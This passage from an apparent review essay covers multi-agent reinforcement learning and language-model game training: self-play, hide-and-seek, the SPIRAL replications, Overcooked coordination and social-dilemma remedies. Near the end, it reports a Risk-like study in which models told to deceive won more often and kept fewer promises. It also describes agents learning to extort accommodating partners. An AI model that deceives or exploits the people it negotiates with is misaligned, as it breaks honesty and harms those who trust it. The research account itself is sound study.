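Here *x* is the hider's strategy, *y* is any strategy for the searcher, *u*(*x*, *y*) is the hider's average payoff, and *v* is the value. Hiding on the left 70 per cent of the time has an exploitability of 0.4, always hiding there has an exploitability of 1, and choosing a side at random has an exploitability of 0.

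Ordinary results can conceal this weakness. A hider who always uses the left side breaks even against a searcher who picks at random, but would lose every round to one who noticed the habit.

Self-play doesn't automatically reach an equilibrium. If each player responds only to the other's latest strategy, the two can keep cycling through the same strategies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players instead respond to everything the other has done so far, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Self-play with large neural networks only approximates such procedures and can leave serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, from 2022, describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program of the AlphaZero type. The opponent beat KataGo in almost every game, although it lost to human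 amateurs.

### Hide-and-seek

The hiding game is so small that its players soon run out of things to discover. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put a similar contest into a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each moment, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers had to stay still at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

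The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that have led to reward. They got nothing for touching the boxes or ramps, but over hundreds of millions of games they went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place.
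3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in by moving a ramp up to the shelter.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulated physics allowed an agent to push itself along while holding the box under its feet.
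6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The sequence is a clear example of an autocurriculum, because each new strategy made the other side's old one inadequate. It also resembles the arms race of the Machiavellian account, except that these agents gave up nothing to maintain their skill. In González-Forero and Gardner's energy model, similar arms races collapsed because every individual had a larger brain to feed.

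But hide-and-seek was also partly cooperative. Hiders on the same team shared a reward, so teammates were playing a common-payoff game. They often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Rivalry between the teams clearly drove the sequence of strategies, but the agents were practising teamwork throughout, so we can't tell from the experiment what rivalry alone would have taught them.

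Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek experience helped the agents with other tasks. On several tests of memory, navigation and building, agents with that experience learned faster or finished with better scores than agents trained from scratch, but Baker and colleagues describe the differences as "not drastic".

### Games as practice for reasoning

Later work reports much larger benefits for language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation) and then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods that they value differently. Such trades can benefit both players, but only winning or losing counted here, so the game was still zero-sum.

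One model played both sides and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Since the two sides of a game may not have equal chances, the researchers kept a running average of the results for each side and trained the model on the difference:

advantage = result − average result for that side of that game

Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per move to almost nothing, and its scores on the reasoning tests fell.

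The researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The average scores on eight tests were as follows:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
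| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Other comparisons varied the opponent. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. Training against a fixed model, either Mistral or Gemini, improved performance at first but soon stopped helping. By the end, the model trained against Gemini was winning 62.5 per cent of its games against it, whereas the self-play model still won only about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the self-play model kept learning because its opponent kept improving.

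They also used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for shared patterns in the written reasoning. Late in training, the trained model worked through a problem case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. The similar rates of case-by-case reasoning suggest that this habit may have carried over from games to mathematics, but the model could also have learned it from ordinary mathematical text.

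The three base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no further training in answering questions, gained the most. The two models that already had such training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the base models' improvement may have come from learning to reason at length before answering.

### What happened when others tried it

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got a smaller effect. The average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5 per cent, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with the 10.5 points Liu's team found. About half of the smaller gain came from one mathematics test, Minerva. Scores did not improve on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and fell from 50 to 45 per cent on another, the AMC. These competition tests are short, so the fall amounts to about two questions.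 Feng's team was also promoting a competing method, so it had less reason to get the best out of the original.

Feng and colleagues also criticize self-play for rewarding any reasoning that wins. In poker, a win earns the same reward whether the model reasoned that "king beats queen" or carefully calculated the odds, although only the calculation is useful elsewhere. They therefore had GPT-4 grade how general the reasoning was and how well it developed during a game, and used the grades to adjust the reward. The model then scored higher than with ordinary self-play on eight of nine tests, but its reward now depended on GPT-4's grades as well as on who won.

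Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tried to separate the effect of self-play from the effect of imitating a stronger model. They first trained four models on games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then added self-play. For comparison, they trained the same models on Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems. With the three original games, the averages over 13 tests were:

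| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play as well | After imitating other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 61.8% |

Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model's reasoning, and for three of the four models it made little difference whether that reasoning was about games. Self-play came after the imitation training, so it may have had less room to improve the models. These results therefore don't contradict Liu's, but they make it harder to attribute large gains in reasoning to competition itself.

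Training on a wider range of games helped more. Li and colleagues had language models write 26 new zero-sum games and checked that the code followed the rules. When they kept the amount of training data fixed but increased the number of game families from four to 23, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation training rose from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent. This is evidence that variety helps, but every game was zero-sum, so it leaves open whether cooperative games would have done as well.

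### Two players and two doors

The equilibrium guarantee no longer holds when players share a reward. Suppose two players each choose the left or the right door without talking, and both receive 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. A pair that trains together will soon settle on one door and score 1 every time. A second pair, trained separately from the first, will do equally well but may settle on the other door.

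Now take one player from each pair. If each door is equally likely to become a pair's convention, the two conventions match half the time, so strangers average

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Both pairs reached an equilibrium in training and got the highest possible score, but a player from a "left" pair will always score 0 with a partner from a "right" pair. If success depends on three such conventions, each with two equally likely versions, players trained in different pairs will agree on all three only one time in eight.

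This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, even one with several equilibria. Suppose a hider and a searcher have learned different equilibria in separate training runs. The hider's strategy guarantees the hider at least the value, and the searcher's strategy guarantees that the hider gets no more than the value, so when they meet, the hider gets exactly the value.

A second difference is that an opponent's departure from equilibrium in a zero-sum game can't push a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy below the game's value, whereas a partner's unexpected move in a common-payoff game may harm both players. An agent that has played only with competent copies of itself has never had to cope with such moves.

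### Cooking with strangers

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) demonstrated the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative video game. Two cooks work in a cramped kitchen and receive the same reward for every soup they deliver. They have to fetch onions, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the counter without getting in each other's way.

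Agents trained through self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners. Researchers then recorded people playing together, built a model that imitated them, and trained new agents with that model as a partner. The new agents generally worked better with real people than the self-play agents did.

Their remedy needs human data for every new task. DJ Strouse and colleagues avoided this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained many self-play agents separately, and these developed different conventions. They also saved copies from early, middle and late in training, so that some partners were clumsy and others expert. A new agent then learned to cook with all of them. It did better with people than ordinary self-play agents, and people preferred it as a partner.

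The door game shows how the two remedies differ. If 80 per cent of people choose the left door, an agent that has learned this from human data will score 0.8 on average with a stranger. An agent trained with partners of both kinds can't average more than 0.5 in a single round if the next partner is equally likely to choose either door. But if the game lasts ten rounds and the stranger always uses the same door, the agent can copy the stranger's choice after the first round. It would then average 0.5 in the first round and score 1 in each of the others, for an average total of 9.5 out of 10, compared with 5 for an ordinary self-play agent.

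So varied partners help only if the agent has time to learn from what they do. Even then, two agents that always copy each other's last move could keep swapping doors and never meet, so it matters whether some training partners also adapt.

Predicting what a partner will do next is difficult even for much larger models. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models that can interpret images to predict another cook's next action in situations from Overcooked. OpenAI's o3 was right 40.5 per cent of the time and no other model exceeded 27 per cent, while guessing would have given 16.7 per cent. Most of the models were far better at identifying the objects in the kitchen than at predicting the other cook's next action. Newer models now outperform all of them, and a model might work well with a partner without predicting every step.

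### Payoffs and co-players

The Overcooked agents did badly with strangers because they had only ever played with copies of themselves, so the results don't show that cooperative games are bad training. Designers choose a game's rewards separately from the co-players. Xu and colleagues define cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games entirely by their rewards, so the definitions don't specify who the other players are or how they trained.

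| | Copies of the learner | One fixed co-player | Varied co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum** | AlphaZero; language models playing poker against themselves | Language models playing against Gemini | Players who meet many styles of opponent |
| **Common-payoff** | Self-play cooks in Overcooked | Cooks training with a model of human play | Cooks training with many separate agents |

"Self-play" describes only the first column, although people often use it to imply competition too. Hide-and-seek fits in both rows because the agents had both opponents and teammates. The same network normally controlled all of them.

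An experiment that changes both the payoffs and the partners can't show which mattered. Comparing self-play poker with Overcooked played with varied partners, for instance, would confuse the effect of rivalry with that of familiarity. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison of payoffs because it used self-play throughout. It trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give one another hints. Another version trained on all three games.

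They then tested the models on seven sets of questions in three ways. The models answered alone, in a debate where agents argued against each other, or in a system where agents worked together. The average scores were:

| Training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the games | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
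| Small Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debates and cooperative training helps most in teamwork. Their figures fit the claim about debates, though the margins are small. The claim about teamwork fits poorly, because the poker and Hanabi models did equally well there. Differences of one point mean little, since one more correct answer on one of the mathematics competitions would raise an average by about half a point. The mixture did best in both group settings, so the results don't favour training only on zero-sum games or only on cooperative ones.

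The choice of opponent sometimes had a larger effect. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert got better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four, which it had not practised. One trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game, including another kind of poker. These results agree with Liu's finding that a learner trained against an opponent that never changes learns too narrowly.

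Yuan and colleagues measured skill at Hanabi only by having each model play with copies of itself. A hint in Hanabi can mean whatever the players have come to use it to mean, so two copies of a model can score well with a private code that no one else would understand.

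## How agents learn to cooperate in mixed-motive environments

Two Hanabi players who don't share a code want the same result but fail because they misunderstand each other. In a mixed-motive game, players can understand each other perfectly and still do badly, because each gains by not cooperating. Such a game is a **social dilemma** if selfish choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would.

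Training in social dilemmas might make agents more cooperative, and it might also make them more capable at unrelated tasks, as SPIRAL reported for training on zero-sum games. These two benefits need separate evidence, because an agent can become a better partner without getting better at mathematics.

### Why independent learners defect

In the foragers' prisoner's dilemma, two sharers get 3 each, two keepers get 1 each, and a keeper who meets a sharer gets 5 and leaves the sharer with 0. A forager always gets more in a single round by keeping, so two foragers who learn by reinforcement, each treating the other as part of the environment, keep more and more often.

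Playing repeatedly can change this. Suppose each forager shares until the other keeps, and from then on keeps for ever. How well this threat works depends on the **discount factor**, written γ, which is the value now of a reward of 1 in the next round. A forager who always shares gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. One who keeps gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Sharing is at least as good when

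3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), and therefore γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With γ at 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and keeping only 14. So two patient foragers who both retaliate have no reason to cheat.

However, learners may never find this arrangement. Early in training, the other player moves almost at random, so keeping brings an immediate reward and isn't punished later. Once both have learned to keep, a player who tries sharing gets 0 instead of 1. The threat of retaliation is useful only if one player has already learned to retaliate and the other to share, and neither has a reason to learn its part first.

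*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies which strategies are stable for learners that remember only the previous round. In its game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. Permanent retaliation can be stable if γ > *c*/*b*, which is the foragers' condition applied to different payoffs. But it becomes unstable when learners give future payoffs a lot of weight and rarely experiment. It also lets one accidental defection end cooperation for good.

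A more robust strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both made the same move last time and defects otherwise. After a lapse, the players defect together once and then go back to cooperating. This milder penalty deters cheating only if γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*). It would not work for the two foragers, because cheating brings 5 and then 1, while sharing brings 3 in each round. The totals are equal, so even slight impatience makes cheating the better choice.

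In Geng's simulations, learners often learned win-stay, lose-shift even when they began by defecting. Each update used a limited sample of games, and the random variation this caused sometimes pushed learners out of mutual defection. Independent learners therefore commonly end up in mutual defection, but not inevitably.

A high rate of cooperation can also be misleading. Geng and colleagues found that in a single-round game, learners with optimistic initial estimates could settle on cooperating most of the time, even though defecting earned a higher reward. The learners had explored too little to correct their estimates, and the effect disappeared when they explored enough.

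### Rewards that include other agents

The most direct remedy is to change the rewards. One method makes agents averse to inequality. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, give a formula that amounts to this:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average)

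If α and β are both 0.5, a forager who keeps while the other shares gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the one who shares gets −2.5. Sharing is now the best reply to a partner who shares, since 3 is more than 2.5, but keeping is still the best reply to a partner who keeps. The foragers are no longer tempted to cheat, yet each still has to trust the other, much like the players in a stag hunt.

Another method adds a fraction of the partner's reward to the agent's own. If the fraction is more than two-thirds, each forager does better by sharing, whatever its partner does. At 0.7, for instance, a forager whose partner shares gets 5.1 for sharing and 5 for keeping, while a forager whose partner keeps gets 3.5 for sharing and 1.7 for keeping.

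Both methods assume that agents can observe one another's rewards and that someone has the authority to change what the agents learn from. These assumptions are reasonable when one company trains all the agents, but much less reasonable when the agents belong to competing firms.

A group can also earn a higher total reward while dividing the work unfairly, which the total doesn't show. In Cleanup, a standard test environment, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody clears away waste. Kim and Sycara point out that some agents often do all the cleaning while others collect the apples and give the cleaners part of their reward. The group's total is high, but the cleaners never earn rewards directly from the game.

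Kim and Sycara's method calculates two changes to an agent's behaviour, one that would increase its own return and one that would increase the group's average. If these conflict, the method favours whichever return is currently lower and removes the part of the change that would reduce the other. They prove that, under certain mathematical assumptions, neither return falls if the learning steps are small enough. They report better group results and fairer individual rewards in Cleanup and two other games. These are measures of cooperation, and agents can improve on them without becoming more capable at anything else.

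### Reputation and choice of partner

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can't rely on retaliation, but they can use reputation. In one of Geng's models, an agent gains a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, and others cooperate only with partners they believe to be good. They see a partner's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assume that it is good. Cooperation is stable if

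γ*q* > *c*/*b*

If helping gives the recipient twice what the helper loses and γ is 0.9, agents must be able to see reputations in more than 56 per cent of encounters.

In this simulation, the researchers made the agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation. The agents therefore did not have to learn to punish, and learned only how to treat partners with a good reputation.

The simple reputation rule is also flawed because it gives an agent that refuses to help a cheat the same bad reputation as the cheat. Geng and colleagues found that eight norms that are more discriminating avoid this and can sustain cooperation if reputations are almost always visible. But these norms assume that everyone judges behaviour by the same standards.

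Partner choice can also deter cheating. In Tomasello's account of human foraging, people who shared fairly were chosen again. If foragers abandon a partner who keeps instead of sharing, and he then has to work alone for 1 per round, leaving him has the same effect as permanent retaliation, and sharing earns at least as much as keeping when γ is at least 0.5. But if he can find a new, trusting partner every round, he gets 5 each time and has no reason to share. Partner choice works only if cheats have trouble replacing the people they cheat, either because partners are scarce or because others hear about the cheating.

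### Punishment that adapts

A group can also punish defectors, though doing so reduces the punisher's own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents designed to try to avoid wasteful punishment. Each agent has a separate neural network that learns which actions by another player would reduce the agent's own reward most. The agent may punish a player who takes one of these actions, with a larger penalty for more harmful actions. It punishes less often if earlier penalties failed to reduce defection.

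They analysed a game in which five players each have 1 unit and can put it into a pool. The pool triples and the players divide it equally, so a player who contributes gets back only 0.6 and loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a defector by δ, contributing pays when

4δ > 0.4, and therefore δ > 0.1

In simulations, the players cooperated fully when δ was at least 0.3, even if punishing greatly lowered the punisher's own payoff. At 0.2, they cooperated fully only when that loss was fairly small.

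Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four games played on a grid. In the Coin Game, an agent gains a point for any coin, but its partner loses two points if the coin was the partner's colour. The other games were versions of the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, and a foraging game in which harvesting forbidden berries permanently reduces the value of other berries. The combined rewards, not counting fines or the cost of imposing them, were as follows:

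| | Full method | Without the network that detects harm | Without "APr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

Detecting harmful actions was essential. Removing "APr", which appears to be the adaptive probability of punishing, made almost no difference to these scores. APr may still have reduced what the agents spent on punishment, which the scores leave out.

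The main assumption is that agents punish according to a formula. They learn how to act in the game, but they can't learn to leave the punishing to others. Tang and colleagues also tested several competing methods in which agents could choose punishment as an ordinary action. In the Coin Game, most of these agents never learned to use it effectively, and with one method, both agents ended up punishing everything and collecting no coins. The experiment therefore shows that well-aimed punishment produces cooperation, but not why selfish agents would keep punishing when doing so lowers their own reward. The scores cover only the social dilemmas and do not measure ability at unrelated tasks.

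### Learning to cooperate from varied co-players

Changing the other players may lead agents to cooperate even if the rewards stay the same. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents were sequence models, the broad type of neural network behind language models, though these were far smaller. Such a model can adapt during a game through **in-context learning**, which means it uses the record of earlier rounds without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

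Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent received no label identifying which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from how the opponent played.

The researchers used two learning methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other trained a model to predict the whole course of a game, including moves and rewards, and then used its predictions to choose better moves:

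probability of a move ∝ predicted probability of the move × exp(β × estimated future reward)

Here β determines how strongly the agent favours moves with higher expected reward. After each batch of games, the researchers retrained the model on the results.

Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training arrangements removed this effect:

| Training | What the learners did with each other |
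|---|---|
| Other learners and fixed strategies, without labels | Cooperated |
| The same mixture, with opponents identified | Defected |
| Other learners only | Defected |

In the last case, the researchers also left out the initial training on games between fixed strategies.

Weis and colleagues explain the results through **extortion**, a way of playing that makes cooperation the other player's best option while taking most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. With the foragers' payoffs, for example, an extortioner could choose its next move like this:

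| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner shares |
|---|---|
| Both shared | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner shared | 1/2 |
| Only the partner shared | 7/26 |
| Both kept | 0 |

A partner who always shares gets about 1.9 per round, while the extortioner gets about 3.7. The partner would get only 1 by always keeping, so an agent that adapts to improve its own reward learns to share despite the unequal payoffs.

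To test whether this happened in their experiment, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to identify an opponent and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward by exploiting its willingness to adapt.
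3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both did so more, first within games and then increasingly over the course of training.

In the mixed pool, all this happens together. Playing against fixed strategies rewards an agent for adapting during a game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. When both learners can adapt and extort, neither can keep a one-sided advantage, and the pressure on both pushes them towards cooperation.

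The explanation also accounts for the failures to cooperate. An agent that meets only other learners has little reason to develop a general ability to adapt to opponents. An agent that knows who its opponent is can learn a separate response to each kind, without working anything out during the game. In both cases an extortioner has less to exploit, so the learners never get past mutual defection.

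The stages are good evidence for the mechanism, and the researchers repeated the experiments with ten random starting points. But the same training that led two extortioners to cooperate had earlier taught one of them to exploit a partner that could adapt but not fight back. An agent trained this way might cooperate with its equals and still take advantage of a more accommodating partner.

Selfish learners can also cooperate without varied co-players, as Geng's much simpler agents did. The two studies used different learners and games, so the collapse of cooperation among Weis's agents without the pool may not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

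Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from small networks choosing between two moves. Their main experiments measure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and include no unrelated tasks, so they don't show whether working out an opponent's strategy helps an agent reason better on other tasks.

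### Whether social dilemmas create their own curriculum

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued earlier that mixed-motive interaction should make agents more capable. Their paper, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, which they call a manifesto, coined the word "autocurriculum". They start from the difficulty of inventing enough tasks for agents to learn from. Someone alone with a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible, places stones along the edge and then has nothing more to learn. With a second player, Go has occupied people for thousands of years.

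Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation, like competition, can provide new challenges for a long time, because solving one social dilemma tends to create another. If a village overfishes its lake, it can appoint wardens to fine people who take too much, but each villager would prefer the others to pay the wardens. The village then needs a rule about who pays, and after that it needs someone to make sure the wardens are honest.

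Leibo and colleagues accept that the sequence of problems can end quickly when monitoring people is cheap, because the later problems are then smaller. Paying a few wardens, for example, may cost much less than losing all the fish. But they argue that monitoring is often expensive. Reputation doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives people a reason to fake a good reputation.

They also admit that an autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that other animals face social challenges without developing anything like human technology. They suggest that humans escaped the cycle because culture preserved earlier discoveries. One feedback loop they propose is self-domestication, much as Wrangham describes it, in which the punishment of aggressive men and better communication reinforce each other.

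The paper reports no new experiment and lists simulating self-domestication among its open questions. Hide-and-seek soon produced an impressive autocurriculum, but it depended on competition between teams. Tang's punishment experiment doesn't test the argument about institutions, because its agents never choose whether to contribute to punishing.

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its agents live in a small simulated landscape with a nutritious plant, a weed that crowds it out, and a wild food that is less nutritious but easy to gather. Each agent learns only from its own rewards. One game lasts 40 cycles of summer and winter, and training takes a million games.

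Small groups of agents began by gathering wild food. Over time they learned to remove weeds and water the good plants, and they moved around less. This happened only when wild food was scarce and the agents valued distant rewards highly (the discount factor γ was 0.999 in the successful example). Otherwise, they remained foragers.

In larger groups, farming created a social dilemma. Some agents ate the crops without helping to grow them, and farming became unstable. It recovered when the researchers added a way for farming practices to pass from one generation to the next.

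The first half of this story fits Leibo's argument well, because solving one problem created a new one for the agents. The second half fits less well, because the researchers introduced social learning and the agents did not invent an institution to deal with the cheats. The agents did acquire new skills, but the reported measures, such as watering and weeding, concern farming in the same simulated world, so a broader gain in ability remains a prediction of the argument.

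### Testing cooperation with strangers

An agent that cooperates with its training partners may have learned only how those particular partners behave. Melting Pot, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2021, therefore tests reinforcement-learning agents with unfamiliar co-players in mixed-motive games. It separates the rules of a game from the population of other players, so researchers can change either one independently.

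*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. It reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The teams could change only the surrounding software, such as how an agent stored memories or what instructions the model received.

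The agents faced five kinds of situation, all described in text. They had to agree on a pub, haggle over prices, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, or play social dilemmas on a reality show. In some tests, copies of the agent formed the majority, which showed whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, a single copy joined an established group and had to learn its customs. The final tests used situations and co-players that the teams had not seen.

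Scores ranged from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The average was 0.426, although agents approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Situations that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour reduced expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice situations. This suggests that the agents were fitted too closely to those situations, a problem the contest was meant to detect. The scores are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2. The scores also can't show whether cooperative training improves general ability, because the teams did not train the model.

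Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built a set of 20 environments for comparing learning algorithms. In each one, between two and six agents repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a relationship. Some environments concern trust or reciprocity, and four represent real business relationships, including Samsung's joint venture with Sony and Apple's App Store. Researchers can keep the rules the same while changing the reward:

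- **Private:** each agent receives only its own payoff.
- **Integrated:** each agent also receives a fraction of its partners' payoffs.
- **Cooperative:** all agents receive the group's average payoff.

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on every environment with every reward. They compared independent learners with methods that use information about all the agents during training. In 11 of the 20 environments, the type that performed best changed when the reward switched from private to integrated. In the App Store environment, the best independent learner was 8.1 per cent ahead with private rewards but 1.7 per cent behind with integrated ones. The paper's introduction to this result reverses the two directions, but its chart and later discussion support the ones given here.

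With integrated rewards, which include other agents' interests, one of the best independent learners contributed about 35 to 45 per cent of the maximum in environments that required collective action. It did 0.6 to 1.3 per cent better than the best policy of always contributing the same amount. Agents can therefore learn partial cooperation without explicit instructions to cooperate, at least when their rewards already include other agents' interests.

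Adding those interests sometimes prevented learning altogether. In an environment based on the Apache software project, three algorithms produced no valid results in their 39 runs with integrated rewards or their 39 with cooperative rewards, but 35 of their 39 runs with private rewards succeeded. Pant and Yu don't yet know whether the partners' payoffs caused the failures or whether the rewards became too large or too variable.

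These results measure only how well algorithms perform in the environments where they trained, so they do not establish whether an agent trained with integrated rewards would be better at anything else.

### Cooperating in order to win

Agents can also succeed in mixed-motive games by cooperating selectively. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified version of the board game Risk for people and language models. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. The first to reach their goal wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. They can negotiate in private and send troops to support one another, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

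Forty people played a total of 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with AI players only. People won 41.5 per cent of their games, compared with 22.0 per cent for a mixture of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, won 44.6 per cent, which was not significantly different from the human result.

The human players promised support in about 6 of every 100 deals, while the mixture of models made about 38 such promises per 100 deals. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements and the mixture kept 70.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 per cent, was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract calls people significantly less reliable than the models.

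In a further set of games from 162 starting positions, the researchers restricted one player or gave it new instructions:

| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Players did worse with only one negotiating partner, though that difference could be chance, and they clearly did worse when they could not negotiate at all. They needed allies to win, but they also did better when they were less honest with those allies. Instructing a player to deceive raised the share of negotiations containing a deceptive message from 21 to 83 per cent, and the player kept fewer of its agreements.

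The winning score therefore measures skill at a game in which cooperation is useful, rather than willingness to cooperate. In McNally's simulations, intelligence likewise helped some networks cooperate and others cheat. Deception may have worked so well here partly because the opponents were trusting. The models reached a deal in about 94 per cent of their negotiations. A group that remembered and punished dishonesty might have left liars worse off.

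O'Neill and colleagues changed the models' instructions but did not train them on the game. They leave to future work the question of whether negotiating skills learned in the game would carry over even to other strategy games, such as Diplomacy. They also doubt that self-play would be enough to teach these skills, because an agent that negotiates only with itself may never meet an opponent with different goals and weaknesses.

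## What the evolutionary accounts imply for the choice of training environment

Several researchers have used the evolution of human social life as a guide to designing AI agents. They mostly recommend combining cooperation with competition, a more modest proposal than training agents only to cooperate.

### Published proposals

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that AI systems may run out of new things to learn from. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. To get beyond existing knowledge, agents have to generate new experience. An agent alone in a small, unchanging world soon settles into a routine. Other agents can prevent this by continually changing the world around it.

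The researchers want "compounding innovation", in which using one discovery creates the conditions for the next. They doubt that two-player zero-sum games can provide it, because highly skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They recommend combining competition with lasting relationships, learning from others and a shared culture, because each has had only partial success alone. Crowding, for example, drives agents to look for food that others have missed, but doesn't help them reach arrangements that require trust. Imitation spreads discoveries, but if discovering takes much more effort than copying, too many agents copy and too few discover.

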